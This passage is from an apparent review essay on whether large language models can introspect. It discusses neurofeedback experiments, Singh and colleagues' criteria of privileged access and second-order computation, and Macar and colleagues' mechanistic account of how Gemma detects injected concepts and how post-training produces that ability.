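*In-Context Neurofeedback*, by Koshiro Aoki and colleagues, removes this shortcut. It follows a technique in which people lie in a brain scanner and try to make a circle on a screen grow, without knowing which pattern of brain activity controls it. The models had to write the same sentence 50 times. After each attempt they received a score based on their activations, without being told how it was calculated. If a model can learn to control the relevant pattern, rewarding a positive pattern and rewarding a negative one should push it in opposite directions. In the paper's example, the pattern became more positive in both cases, and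 also when the scores were random. Across four models and three sets of sentences, Aoki and colleagues found some of the expected effects, but they were small and inconsistent.

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) found small but significant effects in three of ten models when the sentence was fixed. It also found that copying the pattern of the examples explains at least part of models' control when they can write what they like. The paper describes related evidence that models reason with a small set of representations they can put into words, and that they can strengthen or weaken these on instruction. That would fit both the idea that models can monitor only a small part of their activity and the results of Lindsey's aquarium experiment. A model would then find it much easier to think about a named concept when told to than to discover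 an unnamed pattern from scores.

### Two conditions for introspection

In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue that neither labelling nor concept injection shows that models introspect. Their first condition for introspection is privileged access, which Song and colleagues had already required. Singh and colleagues take it to mean that nobody could solve the task from the input alone. Their second condition is *second-order computation*, meaning that the model's report comes from a representation of one of its own representations.

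The labelling results fail the first condition. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the token vectors, taken before the network's layers had processed them. These vectors encode which words a sentence contains but nothing about the model's processing of them. For the labels based on principal components, the classifiers did as well as the model or better.

They tested the moral direction differently, by shuffling the moral labels at random before working out the direction, so that it no longer corresponded to anything in the meaning of the sentences. The new labels still came from the model's activations, so a model with access to those activations could in principle have learned them. But its accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. On its own this is weak evidence against introspection, since nobody expects a person to report the weighted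 activity of an arbitrary set of neurons. It does suggest, though, that the models had originally learned to recognise kind and unkind sentences.

The same problem affects *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. They gave models text that contradicted something the models had learned, for example that the capital of France is Rome. They used the activations to measure how strongly each answer was represented, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model which group each case belonged to. For the correct answer, one model chose the right group in 48 per cent of cases. A classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome" got 57 per cent right, though it had no indication that there was a conflict. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on something as simple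 as how common each name is.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had also altered the activations, and the model's reports changed accordingly. Singh and colleagues reply that a model could be estimating the answer from the names, and that altering its representation of a name would disturb that estimate too. So a report can depend on an internal state without being about that state. The models could have got these scores without privileged access, though this doesn't prove that they used only the input. Singh and colleagues accept that a better version of the task might require such access.

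Concept injection meets the first condition, because the text is the same with and without the injection. But Lindsey's experiment included only altered and normal trials, so "somebody altered my activations" and "something unusual is going on" were true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations unaltered but began the prompt with an instruction such as "You are obsessed with apples".

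When the only options were an injected thought or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B detected some real injections and gave very few false alarms on normal trials, as Claude had. But they also reported injected thoughts on many trials with the obsessive prompt. Singh and colleagues then added a third option, that somebody had manipulated the text. Llama still chose the injected thought too often and did little better than chance, while Qwen mostly chose the option that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B's results largely matched Lindsey's, but it also failed to distinguish the two kinds of manipulation.

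This is good evidence that the reports don't track injections specifically, but it is less clear that they don't track the model's own states. Someone who unknowingly takes a stimulant may blame her racing thoughts on an exciting film and still be right that her thoughts are racing. Singh and colleagues say in a note that a genuine monitor might similarly lack information about where its states came from. The obsessive prompt, like the injection, must change the activations, so in both conditions the model could be registering that its processing is unusual. Or it could be registering that the *conversation* is unusual, a first-order explanation like the one Carruthers gave for monkeys.

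Singh and colleagues explain their second condition by comparing introspection with reflection in programming languages such as Smith's 3-Lisp, where a program can use the values in its memory and also obtain descriptions of them. Every layer of a network uses the activations of the layer before it, so taking an internal state as input can't be enough for introspection.

Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size, or *norm*, of a layer's activations (the square root of the sum of their squares) exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose a layer has just two activations, normally 3 and 4, so that the norm is 5, and the threshold is 8. If someone adds 6 to the first, the norm rises to about 9.8 and the rule prints its message. The rule might detect most injections and give few false alarms, but Singh and colleagues say that it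 doesn't monitor the activations *as* activations. It links a quantity to a sentence, much as a smoke alarm would if its maker had recorded "I notice smoke" on it.

If someone instead subtracts 6 from the first number, the activations become −3 and 4, the norm is still 5, and the rule prints nothing. Singh and colleagues recommend testing with cases like this. A state that represents interference should respond to interference that doesn't make the activations larger, and should not respond to large activations that interference didn't cause. They would also look for a state that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing and that the model uses for other purposes, such as hedging an answer or changing its approach. Using the state in these ways is close to Putnam's account of knowing, and it involves control, which the rule about large activations lacks.

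Singh and colleagues discuss a strong notion of introspection, and they say that Lindsey and the others define theirs functionally. They also admit that they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. A model could pass their three-answer experiment by learning what each kind of manipulation does to its activations and still not meet their second condition.

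### How one model detects an injection

They recommend looking inside the model, and mention one study as a first step. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Uzay Macar, Li Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, traced the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. They used software that splits a layer's activity into *features*, patterns that tend to occur with a recognisable kind of text, such as geological terms or exclamations of surprise.

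Macar and colleagues found that the model's default answer is "no". Some features in the later layers, which they call gates, push the model towards that answer and are most active when there is no injection. The layers just after the injection contain hundreds of thousands of other features, called evidence carriers, that each respond weakly to a change in a particular direction. An injection activates some of these evidence carriers, which suppress the gates and allow the model to answer "yes".

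Altering the gates confirmed that they affect whether the model reports an injection. When Macar and colleagues reset the most important gates to their normal activity on trials with an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the gates' activity from trials with an injection into trials without one, the model falsely reported an injection up to 25 per cent of the time. Resetting the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the main gate. Besides showing that the report depends on the injection, these experiments identify several of the steps between the two.

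Macar and colleagues also tested whether some concepts just push the model towards "yes". If they did, pushing the activations in the opposite direction should make "yes" less likely. But among pairs of concepts that the model detected well, the difference between the two concept vectors triggered detection in both directions 23 per cent of the time. The size of the concept vector didn't explain detection either, which counts against the simplest version of the rule about large activations. The mechanism combines weak evidence from many directions, but that doesn't settle whether it is second-order. A sceptic could call it an elaborate alarm, and the researchers themselves say it is difficult to distinguish simulated introspection from genuine introspection, or even to define the difference.

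Like Lederman and Mahowald, they found that detecting an injection and naming the concept use largely separate mechanisms. The main gate fits that account well. Many different concepts suppress it, so its activity carries little information about which one the researcher injected.

### Did developers put the ability there or bring it out?

Macar and colleagues found that the ability to detect an injection appears during post-training. The version of Gemma that had only learned to predict text reported an injection on about 40 per cent of trials that had one and 42 per cent of trials that didn't, so its answers didn't distinguish between them. They then tested another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, at successive stages of its training. Learning to imitate good replies didn't help. The ability appeared at the next stage, when the model learned from pairs of replies to make the better one more likely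 relative to the worse one.

The researchers repeated a shorter version of this stage with 5,000 pairs of better and worse replies. Afterwards, the model reported an injection 14 percentage points more often when one was present than when none was. When they trained it only on the better replies, it did worse than chance, and it did worse still when they swapped the better and worse replies. The comparison between the two kinds of reply therefore seems to matter, though nobody knows exactly why.

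Gemma detected injections best when it answered as the assistant in an ordinary chat. It did less well, but still raised no false alarms, when the researchers swapped or removed the user and assistant roles. When they presented the exchange as a story, or as a conversation between two named characters, the model began to report injections that hadn't happened.

The main gate behaves much less distinctively in the version without post-training, which suggests that post-training developed part of the mechanism. This could be taken as evidence that developers put the ability there, but they had no such mechanism in mind. Macar and colleagues removed each subject from the training pairs in turn, and the ability still appeared. When they trained the model on each subject alone, every subject produced the ability to some extent. If the model didn't need to be taught about its own states, the training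 can hardly have passed on a developer's idea of how to monitor them.

Other results suggest that training also leaves some of the ability unused. Weakening a model's trained tendency to refuse requests raised detection considerably, with some increase in false alarms. Macar and colleagues also trained a single list of numbers to add to Gemma's activations on every trial, with or without an injection. This raised detection by 75 percentage points for concepts the list hadn't been trained on, without any false alarms. Because the list never changed, it couldn't itself indicate when there was an injection. Macar and colleagues think it mostly strengthened existing mechanisms and made the model more likely to report what those mechanisms detected.

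So developers probably did some of both. The model probably learned many of the features that respond to an injection by predicting text, since a feature for geological terms helps predict text about rocks. Post-training connected such features to an answer and made "no" the default. Developers most clearly influenced how much evidence the model needs before it says "yes", much as the programmer of version A chose a threshold of 0.7. But the evidence on a given trial comes from the model's activations, and no developer has judged whether that trial contains an injection.

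The meaning of the detecting state is still in question. Lindsey points out that the mechanism must have developed for some other purpose, because no model encountered an injection in training. On a theory like Dretske's or Millikan's, the state therefore can't mean "someone has injected a concept". If it has a function, it might be to register that something doesn't fit the context, and the obsessive prompt would then be a correct use of it, not a mistake. Further training could change this. Macar and colleagues describe work by Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa, who trained models specifically to detect injections. Their best model did so with 95.5 per cent accuracy and no false alarms, and it named 71 per cent of concepts it hadn't met in training. If such training strengthened a state *because* it occurred with injections, that state could have the function of detecting them. The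 engineers would have decided what counted as a right answer without needing to know which of the model's states could provide it.
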